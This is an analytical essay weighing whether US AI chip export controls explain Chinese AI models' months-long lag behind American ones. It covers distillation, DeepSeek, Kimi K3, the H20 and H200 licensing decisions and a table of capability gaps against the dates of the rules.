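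### How each side uses distillation

Supporters of the controls argue that the gap would be wider if Chinese developers had to work without American outputs. Anthropic says people mistake progress based on distillation for proof that the controls have failed. It adds that large-scale distillation itself requires advanced chips. That is true of the whole process, including the reinforcement learning that follows, but the imitation step needs very few chips. In a more careful version of the argument, McGuire says the United States probably can't stop distillation completely, so it should deny Chinese developers the computing power for the parts of training they can't copy.

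Opponents of export controls can reply that chip limits don't stop distillation, the channel that matters. TechRadar's *Chinese military reportedly uses American AI models to train its defense systems* argues that distillation doesn't need the restricted chips because someone else has already paid for the expensive part. This holds for the small models in that article, which can run on modest hardware, but much less for a model like K3, which needs a great deal of training that no teacher model can supply.

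The two sides also disagree about what would happen if the United States stopped distillation. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts a temporary setback, worst for independent developers such as Moonshot, because large technology companies have plenty of their own data. Lambert wrote in February that blocking distillation completely looked almost impossible and that restricting chip sales would have far more effect. The agencies nevertheless want American companies to try, and suggest secretly giving suspected distillers slightly altered answers. Customers wrongly suspected of distilling would get those answers too.

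## The argument that a lasting gap shows the controls work

Supporters of the export controls reason from the lag to its cause. Their argument has five steps:

1. Chinese AI companies have the researchers and the money to build frontier models.
2. They do not have enough advanced chips.
3. They lack chips because the United States and its allies refuse to sell them.
4. Their models have stayed months behind American ones.
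5. Therefore the controls explain the lag, and without them Chinese models would be about as good as American ones.

Good evidence supports both the chip shortage and the lag, and the controls clearly cause much of the shortage. It is less certain whether Chinese companies have enough money. The conclusion also requires an estimate of how far behind these companies would be if they could buy all the chips they wanted, which supporters have asserted but not calculated.

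### DeepSeek R1 and Amodei's reply

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. Its app soon reached the top of Apple's App Store, and American markets fell (NBC DFW, 2025). Nvidia's shares lost about 17%. On 29 January, Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the controls might even be speeding up Chinese progress. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, took the opposite view the same day in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*.

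Amodei measured DeepSeek's lag using V3, the base model behind R1. DeepSeek had trained V3 in November and December 2024. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet nine to twelve months before the essay, and Sonnet was still much better at real-world coding. He concluded that V3 came close to American models trained seven to ten months earlier, though Sonnet was released only six months before V3.

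The estimate also leaves out R1, the model that caused the alarm. Amodei thought R1 performed similarly to OpenAI's o1, whose full version was only weeks older. He considered this near-parity a temporary effect of a new training method. Developers had just begun using reinforcement learning to make models reason, and raising spending on it from $100,000 to $1 million brought huge gains, so any company with a strong base model could produce a good reasoning model. He expected the near-parity to end as spending rose to hundreds of millions of dollars. The Chinese lag did grow during 2025 but shrank again in 2026.

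DeepSeek had reported a training cost of about $6 million for V3, which many people took as a sign that chips mattered less than Washington assumed. Amodei replied with a rough calculation. He guessed that the cost of training a model of a given quality falls about fourfold a year, so matching Claude 3.5 Sonnet should have been three to four times cheaper by the time of V3. V3 was also weaker than Sonnet, which he thought would halve the cost again. On these figures, V3 should have cost about an eighth as much as Sonnet. Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's", so V3's cost was on trend if that means $50 million and slightly high if it means $30 million.

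He also argued that cheaper training doesn't reduce the demand for chips. A developer that learns to train a $10 million model for $5 million will usually still spend $10 million and get a better model. American developers can copy DeepSeek's methods and apply them to more chips.

Part of Amodei's essay conflicts with the claim that the lag proves the controls work. DeepSeek reportedly had 50,000 Nvidia H100s, H800s and H20s, worth about $1 billion. Amodei guessed that this was within a factor of two or three of what the major American developers had, and wrote that DeepSeek was not "substantially more resource-constrained" than they were. If he was right, a chip shortage can't explain most of the lag. He defended the controls mainly for what they would do later, when the best models would need far more chips than a company could get through loopholes.

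Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology made a similar case to a House subcommittee in May 2025. According to Export Compliance Daily's *Lawmakers Hear Mixed Feedback on How Best to Protect AI Tech Lead* (2025), she said DeepSeek had used chips imported in 2023, before stricter rules covered them. She called the controls "a huge success", then added that they at least "had the signs" of one.

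Amodei thought AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027 and require millions of chips. If China could get that many, it and the United States would both have such AI, and China might gain the upper hand by directing more of it to military use. Otherwise, only the United States and its allies would have it, at least for a while, and they might turn that lead into a lasting one. He thought only well-enforced export controls could keep China from getting millions of chips.

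China has since got them, at least by the Institute for Progress's count, which put the computing power available to China in October 2026 at 4.6 million H100-equivalents, though many companies share it. Amodei also thought it would be hard to hide even $10 billion worth of smuggling. An estimate from 2026 puts the restricted Nvidia chips in China at about that value, so the controls have leaked more than he expected. He can fairly reply that he asked for well-enforced controls, but in that case the lag since 2025 doesn't test the policy he recommended.

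### The case in 2026

Chris McGuire, who worked on the controls in the Biden White House, told the Council on Foreign Relations after Kimi K3 came out that China was keeping the gap to six to eight months only by relying more on American technology. K3 is too large for an ordinary computer, so it has to run on AI chips in data centres, and American companies design almost all of those chips.

This reliance shows that the United States still has something to withhold. But if Moonshot trained K3 on banned Nvidia chips, as the White House has alleged, then K3's lag does not show how far behind a Chinese company would be without them. The allegation therefore gives more support to the view that stricter enforcement would lengthen the lag than to the view that the existing controls caused it.

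In the 2026 Council on Foreign Relations podcast *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working*, McGuire explained why good Chinese models had not surprised him. He compared the controls to slowly boiling a frog, because staying six months behind gets more expensive as training frontier models takes more chips. If training compute grows fourfold a year and nothing else changes, a developer six months behind always needs half as much compute as the leader. When the leader's training run costs $100 million, the follower needs $50 million worth of computing power, which many companies can afford. When it costs $10 billion, the follower needs $5 billion worth, which is much harder to smuggle or rent unnoticed.

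He even thought that by 2027 or 2028 all the chips in China might not be enough to train a frontier model in a reasonable time. That looks too pessimistic. If the trend since GPT-4 continues, the largest training run in mid-2027 will take roughly 10^28 operations. The 3.6 million H100-equivalents that the Institute for Progress counted inside China could complete that run in under three months at 40% of their peak speed. But no Chinese company controls anything close to that many, so his warning is much more plausible for a single developer.

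Anthropic makes the fullest version of the argument in *2028*, a policy paper from May 2026. It credits Chinese developers with excellent researchers, cheap energy and plenty of data, but says they lack computing power. It calls the export controls "incredibly successful" and says China's lag is small because of talent, loopholes in the controls and distillation. Anthropic believes China could have matched or surpassed American AI if its access to American computing power had not been limited. It thinks the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if Washington closes the loopholes and stops distillation.

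According to Seth, Anthropic's Tarun Chhabra said in July that the American lead could have been 12 to 18 months without distillation, instead of six to nine. Chhabra did not explain how he had worked this out. Based on the compute figures, distillation could have saved Chinese developers six or seven months at most, so the lower end of his range is possible only if distillation accounts for nearly all of the unexplained difference.

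The effect of tighter chip controls is also uncertain. *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026), by the research firm Rhodium Group, estimates that strict enforcement against smuggling and remote access, and an end to H200 licences, would raise American computing power in 2027 from six times China's to 12 times. If training compute grows four- to fivefold a year, that doubling would add five or six months to China's lag when compute alone matters, and about three months when both countries share better algorithms. A six-month lead would then become nine to 12 months, which only just reaches the bottom of Anthropic's range.

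### Talent, money and chips

Even strong supporters of the controls accept that China has the talent. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD) credited China with brilliant engineers, plenty of data and subsidised power stations in *Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party* (2026), its January testimony to the House Foreign Affairs Committee. It called the lack of advanced chips the "central bottleneck". A month earlier, Chhabra (2025) told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that access to chips and chipmaking tools was the most significant factor Washington could control.

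The argument is weaker at ruling out a lack of money as a cause of the gap. DeepSeek's founder said in 2024 that money had never been the problem, and Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years. But Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* lists limited capital, along with the controls, as a reason Chinese developers, especially startups, are short of computing power. Anthropic's own paper also says they lack the revenue and capital to pay for enough of it. If so, lifting the controls would have closed only part of the gap. Supporters could reply that investors would put in more money if these companies could buy more chips, but nobody knows how much more.

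The evidence for a chip shortage is strong. In June 2026, David Feith, a former Trump administration official now at the Hudson Institute, cited Chinese executives' complaints, Beijing's protests and large-scale smuggling as signs "of a policy that is biting" (Feith 2026, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs*). This evidence shows that Chinese companies want more chips than they can legally buy, but a company may need the extra chips mainly to serve customers, so it doesn't show how much better the best Chinese models would be with them.

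In its evidence to Congress, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies cited Tang Jie's remark about a widening gap, as *Red Lines* did. The remark was not about chips, so it is less direct evidence than it sounds. Yao Shunyu said at the same conference as Tang that production capacity was the main bottleneck, which supports the foundation's case better.

AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025) argues that controls on chipmaking machines badly held back Chinese chipmaking. Without American pressure on the Netherlands, China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, would have received its first extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine, which prints the finest circuits, in 2019. It could by now be the world's second-largest producer of advanced AI chips. But the article concludes that the controls on AI chips "have not seriously slowed" improvements in Chinese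 models. That conclusion may have been premature, because the article appeared in July 2025 and the lag more than doubled by the end of the year.

Beijing also contributed to the shortage by restricting imports of the H20 after the United States had allowed them again, and Feith thought Chinese resistance might partly explain why no H200s had arrived by April 2026. AI Frontiers cites media reports that up to 80% of China's AI chips may have been unused in 2025, many in poorly managed data centres. The controls may have contributed to this waste by encouraging state-owned companies to buy chips for political reasons.

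It is also unclear how much computing power the controls have kept from Chinese developers. On 3 December 2026, Jensen Huang, until recently Nvidia's chief executive, told the Senate Banking Committee that he had probably become aware around 2025 that some Nvidia chips might be reaching China through smuggling. *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026) reports that he did not tell senators how many chips went to Megaspeed. If the number was very large, the lag is weaker evidence about the effect of denying China chips.

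### What would have happened otherwise

China would probably lag even without the controls. A follower has to discover or copy what the leader did and then train a model, and the leader keeps improving in the meantime. Developers outside China that can freely buy American chips trail the frontier too, and even Meta scored below Moonshot on Artificial Analysis' index in July 2026. The controls may still account for some of China's lag, but the lag alone doesn't show how much.

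Critics can also object that no change in the gap seems to count against the controls if a steady gap means they work and a shrinking gap means they need tightening. Anthropic treats a lead of several months as a success for the controls. McGuire wanted to cut off China's access to American computing power because China was not falling further behind. In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House committee on China warned that the assumption of a safe six-month lead "no longer holds" in areas such as cybersecurity, and asked for stronger action.

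Supporters answer that they are comparing China's progress with what it would have been without the controls. McGuire argues that Chinese AI would "certainly be better" if its developers had more computing power, and that without the controls China would have built some of the world's largest data centres with massive state subsidies. On this view, the controls can work even if China is catching up. For example, the lag might fall from nine months to five with the controls, but to two without them.

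This is a good answer to people who cite a shrinking gap as proof that the controls have failed. But it also means a lasting gap doesn't prove the controls work, because the gap might have lasted without them. McGuire himself said it was hard to know where China would be relative to the United States if it had more chips. Supporters therefore need evidence about what more chips would do for Chinese models, and the lag in months is only a small part of that evidence.

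Their forecasts will be a better test. Companies need months to install chips and more months to train a model on them, so the November 2026 rule on overseas data centres should mainly affect models released in late 2027 and 2028. If the rule cuts Chinese developers' computing power but they stay six months behind through 2028, supporters will have to explain why. If the lag grows to a year, their case will be much stronger, though tighter defences against distillation could also be responsible.

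### Why a few months might matter

In October 2026, Jake Sullivan, who had called in 2022 for as large a lead as possible, put the American lead at about six months (The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026)). Sebastian Mallaby, the host of McGuire's podcast, doubts that a lead of three to six months matters, because a country could gain or lose more time than that in putting AI to work in companies and armed forces. McGuire replied that no country could make up a lead of 18 to 24 months by adopting AI faster, and that even a short lead helps to offset China's possible advantage in adoption.

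A short lead is worth more if AI is about to speed up AI research. Suppose Chinese developers are six months behind, and models of a certain quality make research three times as fast. By the time Chinese developers reach that level, American developers will have spent six months making progress that would previously have taken 18. Chinese research then speeds up too, so the lag is still six months, but the difference in capability has tripled. Six months would be far more valuable to a government that could use that difference immediately, for example in cyberattacks.

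The lag itself would grow if Chinese research sped up less than American research. Anthropic expects this because AI systems that do research need chips, both to run on and to test their ideas. More computing power would produce better algorithms and then better models, which would do more of the research. Supporters expect this cycle to turn a temporary lead into a lasting one.

As McGuire points out, Chinese developers would also gain more from distilling better American models, so they would keep improving while American developers accelerated. The forum post *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls* objects that China could steal the first very powerful models almost immediately, but adds that it might then lack the computing power to run enough copies to compete.

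Supporters can't assume that this acceleration will be decisive. Rhodium Group describes AI's contribution to AI research as a spectrum and says that models that build their successors without human help are not yet possible but may be close. It is unclear whether reaching that point would give the leader a decisive advantage or just another gradual increase in speed. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer. This supports the view that a lead is becoming more valuable, but not that a six-month lead would be decisive.

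If very powerful AI is many years away, the case for the controls is weaker. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) notes in an issue brief that China would then probably have time to build its own chip industry. In February 2026, Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* went further, arguing that progress had slowed so much that strict controls made little sense. That premise is now out of date, because the best American score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose from about 154 at the end of 2025 to 166 in September 2026. Still, fast progress doesn't by itself mean that superintelligence, AI far better than people at all mental work, is imminent.

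Anthropic also values a lead because it would give American developers time to slow down. Amodei wants developers to improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up, and his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposes principles for legislation. An American slowdown would use up some or all of a six-month lead unless Chinese developers slowed too. According to Rhodium Group, this is why Anthropic and its allies favour the strictest possible chip controls.

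### Who benefits

Anthropic's position suits its commercial interests. It competes with Chinese developers, and it doesn't sell Claude in China, so unlike Nvidia it loses no Chinese customers because of the controls. McGuire notes that every American AI company is short of chips, so a chip that Nvidia can't sell to China may go to one of them instead. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) adds that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. Investors are more likely to believe in such a market if Chinese competitors look dependent on loopholes and copying.

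McGuire, Chhabra, Sullivan and Feith have less obvious commercial interests in common, but all four worked on technology or national security policy in government. McGuire, Chhabra and Sullivan served in the administration that introduced the 2022 controls, so whether the controls succeed reflects on their work. Their experience also gives them knowledge of the policy that outsiders lack.

Some of what these supporters say doesn't serve their interests. Anthropic admits that Chinese developers are short of capital, which weakens the claim that chips alone hold them back. It has also called for slower AI development, which would restrict its own products, though Karpf points out that it did so while it was ahead.

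## The argument that a small gap shows the controls fail

Opponents of the export controls look at the same lag as supporters and draw the opposite conclusion:

1. The United States adopted the controls to hold China well back in frontier AI.
2. If the controls worked, Chinese models would have stayed far behind.
3. While the controls were in force, Chinese developers came within months of American ones, and within weeks on some tests.
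4. Therefore the controls have failed.
5. They have also cost American companies sales and helped Chinese chipmakers.
6. Therefore the United States should relax or drop them.

The third step is broadly true. The first leaves out officials' other stated aim, to keep advanced chips away from China's military. The second is the weakest, because Chinese developers could catch up even if the controls slowed them down. To show that the controls failed, an opponent has to show that Chinese models would be no better today if China had been able to buy chips freely.

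Critics of the controls make four different claims. Some say the controls were pointless because they did not stop Chinese developers from building near-frontier models. Others say Chinese engineers learned to get more out of each chip because chips were scarce. Nvidia usually complains that the controls gave the Chinese market to local chipmakers. The last claim is that the United States gains more when China depends on American chips than when it has to do without them. These claims partly conflict. For example, if the controls had no effect on Chinese developers, they can't have created the scarcity that made those developers more efficient.

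### Huang's and Sacks's case for selling chips

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said at a trade show in Taipei on 21 May 2025 that "all in all, the export control was a failure" (Axios, 2025). Nvidia's share of the Chinese market for AI chips had fallen from 95% to 50% in four years. Huang called Chinese companies talented and determined, and said "the export control gave them the spirit, the energy and the government support" to develop faster (SpaceDaily, *Nvidia CEO Huang says US AI chip export controls a 'failure'*, 2025). China's state-owned China Daily reported his remarks the same day (Ma Si, *US gov AI chip export controls fail, says Nvidia chief*, 2025).

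By October 2025, Huang put Nvidia's share of the Chinese market at zero and said he couldn't imagine any policymaker thinking that was a good idea (Jason Ma, *Jensen Huang says Nvidia went from 95% market share in China*, 2025). *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) cites an estimate by Sigrid Wang of the Chinese advisory firm Hutong Research that Nvidia had 55% of the market in 2025 as a whole. Both figures can be right, because Nvidia sold billions of dollars' worth of chips in China early that year. But market share doesn't directly measure how good Chinese models are.

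David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, defended selling China chips that were a generation behind Nvidia's best. He argued that Chinese companies would keep building with American technology and Huawei would lose sales. The plan needed China's cooperation, but by mid-January 2026 Sacks was saying that China was "rejecting" the H200 and had outfoxed the American strategy, according to a note in Roy's *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (2026).

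Huang resigned in November 2026 but returned as chief executive on 23 November. His written testimony to the Senate Banking Committee ten days later, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), was milder than his earlier remarks and did not call the controls a failure. He said the United States is best served when the world's AI runs on American technology, and that the country should get the most advanced chips first and have access to more of them than any other.

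### The H20 and H200 decisions

On 9 April 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 in China. Officials said they worried that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer, according to Bangkok Post's *Nvidia expects $5.5 bn hit as US targets chips sent to China*. For the quarter ended 27 April, Nvidia (2025) reported H20 sales of $4.6 billion, a tenth of its revenue, and a charge of $4.5 billion for H20 stock and orders it no longer needed.

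In July the administration reversed itself and said it would grant licences. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick made the dependence argument bluntly, saying the aim was to get Chinese developers addicted to American technology. Nvidia's sales in China did not recover immediately. In the quarter that ended that month, its sales to customers with a billing address in China were $2.8 billion, down from $3.7 billion a year earlier (Fortune, 2025). Beijing then discouraged purchases of the chip.

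The H200 decision was more important because the H200 is a much faster chip. According to JD Supra, President Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that he would allow its sale to China in exchange for a 25% fee to the US government. It followed his October summit with Xi Jinping and months of lobbying by Huang. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* lists Trump's stated reasons as American jobs, manufacturing and taxpayers. When the rule came out in January, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, said the sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem."

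None of these reasons was that Chinese models had caught up. At the time, they were about nine months behind US models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the gap was growing.

In 2026, the US government approved H200 sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and TikTok's owner, ByteDance. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from that generation to China in the quarter ended 25 October, then stopped. Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced the halt on 17 November without giving a reason, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

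Beijing refused far more H200s than Chinese companies received. Several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000, so the total would be about 100,000 if all ten approved buyers got that many. AsiaOne reports that about 600,000 others were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports. The H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100, so the stored chips would have added about a sixth to the 3.6 million H100-equivalents that the Institute for Progress counted inside China.

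The US government relaxed the H200 rule when China's lag was long and restricted overseas data centres four months after Kimi K3 had shortened it. If the opponents' argument had guided policy, the controls would have loosened as the gap shrank. Reports of large-scale smuggling also influenced the tightening. At the December hearing, the committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, said that if advanced chips were going to China, "that door must be slammed shut" (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026).

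### The reaction to Kimi K3

Support for the argument peaked during one week in July 2026. The day after Moonshot announced K3, Axios wrote that "America's commanding lead in advanced AI is gone." K3 ranked above Anthropic's Opus 4.8, then seven weeks old, on Arena's general text leaderboard and cost 40% less. Axios said this weakened the case for spending hundreds of billions of dollars on ever-larger data centres. A few days later, Chow wrote in the South China Morning Post that the lead had "seemingly shrunk from months to weeks for the first time." Alibaba, which owns the newspaper, had also just released a new model.

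K3 was still about five months behind on Epoch's index, so the headlines described the tests most favourable to it. The headlines also had little to do with chips. Chow lists three questions that K3 raised in Washington: how tightly to control access to American frontier models, whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models in the US, and how to get more of the world to use American AI. The list does not include whether to keep restricting chip sales.

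According to *Kimi K3 under fire, part 3* (Li, 2026), Chinese officials embraced K3 as evidence of home-grown innovation, but some Chinese developers and technology commentators were far less convinced. Nvidia's Jensen Huang used the occasion to defend open-weight models while the US administration considered restricting Chinese ones (Hess, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang warns US officials about banning Chinese open-weight models*, 2026). In September, *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* (Williams, 2026) warned that the American bet on frontier models could be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative. If she is right, the United States could lose users even if it keeps its lead in capability.

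Supporters of the controls argued that K3 owed much of its quality to the United States, citing the White House's allegations about distillation and banned Nvidia chips. If Moonshot did use such chips, K3 is poor evidence that Chinese developers can manage without American hardware, and the officials who called it home-grown were at least partly wrong. But the controls would also have failed to keep the chips from Moonshot. Supporters attribute this to poor enforcement, though opponents can answer that a rule has to be judged by how it is actually enforced.

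### Models trained on older chips

Supporters of the controls have a good explanation for the first Chinese models that alarmed Washington. DeepSeek trained V3, the base model for R1, in less than two months on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, which Chinese companies could buy legally until late 2023. V3 and R1 therefore show what DeepSeek could do with chips that the first rule allowed, but they are weak evidence of how well the stricter rule that followed has worked.

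DeepSeek may not have used its chips legally. The 2022 controls also restricted the use of chips in Chinese supercomputers above a certain size. *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*, a Reuters report carried by Fidelity, quotes a group that thought DeepSeek's V3 cluster and a Tencent facility using H20s probably breached that restriction. If so, even the early models depended partly on weak enforcement.

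This explanation gets weaker every year. Chips last for several years, so the old stock helped Chinese developers well into 2025, but it can't account for K3, which came out more than two and a half years after the H800 ban and is a much larger model than V3. To explain K3 and its successors, supporters have to point to smuggling, rented chips and legal sales.

Chinese companies have other legal ways around the rules. According to Nanos and colleagues, they are still allowed to build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

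Mueller, director of the Internet Governance Project research group, argues in *Jensen Huang saga hides America's big chip blunder* that Washington can't control computing power without extending its rules to more and more of the digital economy. The rules have spread since 2022, from chips sent to China to rented time in Malaysian data centres. That makes the controls costly and hard to enforce, but it doesn't show that they have no effect.

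Chinese companies' reaction to the November 2026 rule suggests that access to chips matters a great deal to them. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the loss of computing power could delay a future version of its Hunyuan model and that "it sets everyone back in China." Alibaba's chief executive said the company might scale back its long-term plans for data centres. Kok and colleagues also report that bankers had paused work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian site meant to serve ByteDance. These companies have no obvious reason to invent a setback when speaking to investors.

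### Scarcity and efficiency

Chinese developers have become more efficient, matching American models' scores with far less training compute. Chow credits better algorithms, along with fast copying, for much of China's progress since 2022. Brookings suggested in the week of the DeepSeek shock that the controls might be speeding up these efficiency gains.

Supporters reply, as Amodei did, that American developers can copy such methods and apply them to more chips. If a technique halves the compute every developer needs, a 16-fold advantage in chips remains 16-fold. Chinese developers gain ground only if they keep the technique to themselves. Under the formula for lag with shared algorithms, a twofold efficiency gain that only Chinese developers had would shorten China's lag by a little over three months, until American developers copied it. DeepSeek and Moonshot publish many of their methods,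 which makes them easy to copy.

The reply is less convincing for techniques that solve a problem only Chinese developers have. DeepSeek's engineers, for example, put a lot of work into coping with the slow links between H800 chips, by sending less data over them and having the chips keep computing while data is in transit. An American company with fast links gains much less from these techniques, so they can narrow the gap permanently.

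Even so, these efficiency gains mostly offset computing power that the controls took away. The controls would backfire only if scarcity produced efficiency gains that outweighed the lost computing power and that Chinese engineers would not have made anyway. If the controls halved a developer's compute, for example, the developer would need an extra doubling of efficiency to break even. Nobody appears to have measured how much of the Chinese gain came from scarcity. DeepSeek's founder evidently did not think the embargo left him better off, since he called it his company's main problem.

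### Sales lost to Chinese chipmakers

Huang complains about lost market share because, when Nvidia can't sell in China, its customers there buy from Huawei and other chipmakers, which can spend the revenue on better chips. These customers also find faults in the Chinese chips and write software for them, which makes the chips more attractive to later buyers. Mueller concludes that, by restricting sales, the United States is building the rival it fears.

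China was trying to replace foreign chips long before October 2022. The government set up its first national chip investment fund in 2014 and a second in 2019, the year Huawei launched its first Ascend chip for training AI models. A third national fund, worth $47 billion, followed in May 2024. Mueller cites that fund, and Beijing's efforts to steer companies away from Nvidia, as evidence that China wants to be self-sufficient. But the same evidence also supports the other side, because a government that leaves 600,000 H200s in a warehouse to protect its own industry would probably limit Nvidia's sales whatever Washington did.

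However, state money alone had not won Chinese chipmakers many customers. Nvidia's 95% share shows that Chinese companies preferred its chips when they could get them. The controls turned reluctant companies into committed buyers of Chinese chips and gave Beijing a strong argument for self-reliance. Earlier American sanctions on Huawei had a similar effect, so American pressure also influenced some of the chip plans that predate 2022.

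Chinese chipmakers are currently limited more by factory capacity and memory supply than by demand. SMIC, which makes most of China's advanced chips, is running at 98% of capacity, and buyers such as DeepSeek wait more than a year for the newest chips, according to an analyst quoted by Kok and colleagues. Huawei already sells all the chips it can make, so an extra customer raises its prices and its incentive to invest, but not its output this year.

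This also undermines Sacks's plan to take sales from Huawei. If Huawei's chips are sold out, a Chinese company that buys H200s is likely to use them alongside Huawei's chips, not instead of them. American sales could eventually slow Chinese chipmakers by reducing their profits and the number of programmers who learn to use their chips. How quickly that happens depends heavily on the separate controls on chipmaking machines, which limit how fast SMIC can expand even when it has the money.

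### Dependence and deployment

Huang told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2026 that giving up the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country" (Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026). The dependence argument behind this remark is that switching away from Nvidia is hard, because developers write their programs for Nvidia's software and would have to rewrite and retest a great deal of code to move to Huawei's chips. As long as Chinese developers stay with Nvidia, American companies earn money from them and Washington can cut off their chip supply.

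Within days of the November 2026 rule ending their easy access to overseas data centres, Chinese companies warned of delays. Wang estimates that these centres had supplied roughly 30% of the computing power available to them. This dependence had given the United States leverage, but using that leverage also teaches China to avoid being dependent. Tan Kong Yam, an economist in Singapore, told Kok and colleagues that China's most important lesson was not to rely on the goodwill of American business leaders.

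Supporters of the controls object that a Chinese model can match an American model's benchmark score without being deployed as widely, and that chip sales would give China what it lacks most, the capacity to run its models on a large scale. The 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong would have added to that capacity even if they had not improved the best Chinese model. Huang's principle that Americans should have access to more chips than anyone else only partly addresses this concern, because China's capacity would still grow.

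The reply that deployment matters more than model scores has several weaknesses. Some dangerous uses need few chips, since an army or a hacking group can do a lot of harm with one good model and a modest number of servers. Open weights also let Chinese models reach users abroad on other companies' chips. Supporters of the controls who make this reply also can't treat China's lag in scores as proof that the controls work. They would need to compare how much work each country does with AI, which is much harder to measure.

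### Commercial interests

Nvidia has the most obvious interest in selling to China, but the US government now has a financial interest too. A 25% share of Nvidia's licensed sales in the quarter to October 2026 would be about $600 million, so the officials who judge licence applications raise revenue by approving them.

Mueller accuses frontier AI developers of supporting the controls to protect themselves from competition. In China, chipmakers gain from the controls while most AI developers lose. An analyst at Maybank, a Malaysian bank, expects Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu to cope best with the newest rule because they already own data centres and hardware. Startups such as Moonshot and MiniMax may have to rent computing power from those larger rivals. The company whose model most strengthened the opponents' argument is therefore among the most exposed to tighter controls.

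Huang's credibility also suffered in November, after reports that he had an affair with a former Megaspeed executive whom American intelligence officials suspect of spying for China. Huang says he did not believe she was a spy and never gave her confidential information. *Everything Jensen Huang said about China is out the window* (2026), an opinion column in The Straits Times, argued that the scandal had sunk his case for chip sales, whether or not he was right. Mueller complains that it has also crowded out any debate about whether the controls work. He has a point, because Huang's figures on market share and the effect of the controls on Huawei can be checked without trusting him.

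## Comparisons before and after the controls

The gap has both widened and narrowed since 2023, and these changes do not follow the dates of the export rules. France's Mistral and America's Meta, which could buy as many Nvidia chips as they could afford, have also trailed the frontier by many months. A lag of about seven months is therefore weak evidence for or against the controls.

### The gap's course and the dates of the rules

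The table lists the lag on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) alongside the export rules. Each lag is measured from the release of the matching American model, with scores within one point treated as ties, as Epoch does. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, the lag is instead the time since an American model first scored higher.

| Date | Best Chinese model | Lag | Latest change in the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | 01.AI's Yi-34B | 11 months | First controls (October 2022) |
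| May 2024 | DeepSeek-V2 | 14 months | Tighter chip limits (October 2023) |
| September 2024 | Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B | 4 months | No change since |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | 4 months | Controls on high-bandwidth memory (December 2024) |
| July 2025 | Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 4 months | H20 restricted in April, allowed again in July |
| End of 2025 | No clear advance since July | 9 months | No change since |
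| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | 5 months | H200 rule relaxed (January 2026) |
| October 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 6 months | No change to chip limits since |

The last row uses a score from a reader's reply to Abu Baker (2026) in *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform*, a series of short posts on the forum LessWrong. The reader quotes an ECI of 162 for K3.1 Pro, a level that GPT-5.5 Pro first exceeded six months before K3.1 Pro came out. By 5 December the lag had grown to a little over seven months, about a month more than the estimate based on Artificial Analysis' index. By the reader's score, a Chinese model also passed 161 two months before scaling01's forecast range began.

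If the rules affected models quickly, the lag should have grown after each tightening, but it fell to four months within a year of the October 2023 rule. It then more than doubled in the second half of 2025, just after Washington allowed H20 sales again, and shrank in 2026 after Washington relaxed the rule on the H200. Read literally, these dates suggest that looser controls lengthen the gap. But H200s can't have affected the 2026 narrowing, because none had arrived by April, when Kimi K2.6 had already cut the lag to about five months.

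The largest change in the table is also partly an effect of measuring the gap in months. Qwen2.5-72B scored only 3.7 points higher than DeepSeek-V2, but that cut the lag by ten months because American scores had barely risen in the year after GPT-4. In May 2024, when the lag was longest, DeepSeek-V2 was less than two points below the best American model. At the end of 2025, the lag was five months shorter, but the difference in scores was almost nine points.

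Epoch AI's data also provide no baseline from before the controls, since they begin in January 2023, three months after the first rule. The claim that the United States was once three years ahead comes from experts' impressions, which can't be compared with ECI scores. A before-and-after comparison would need several years of scores from before October 2022 to show whether Chinese developers were already catching up and how fast.

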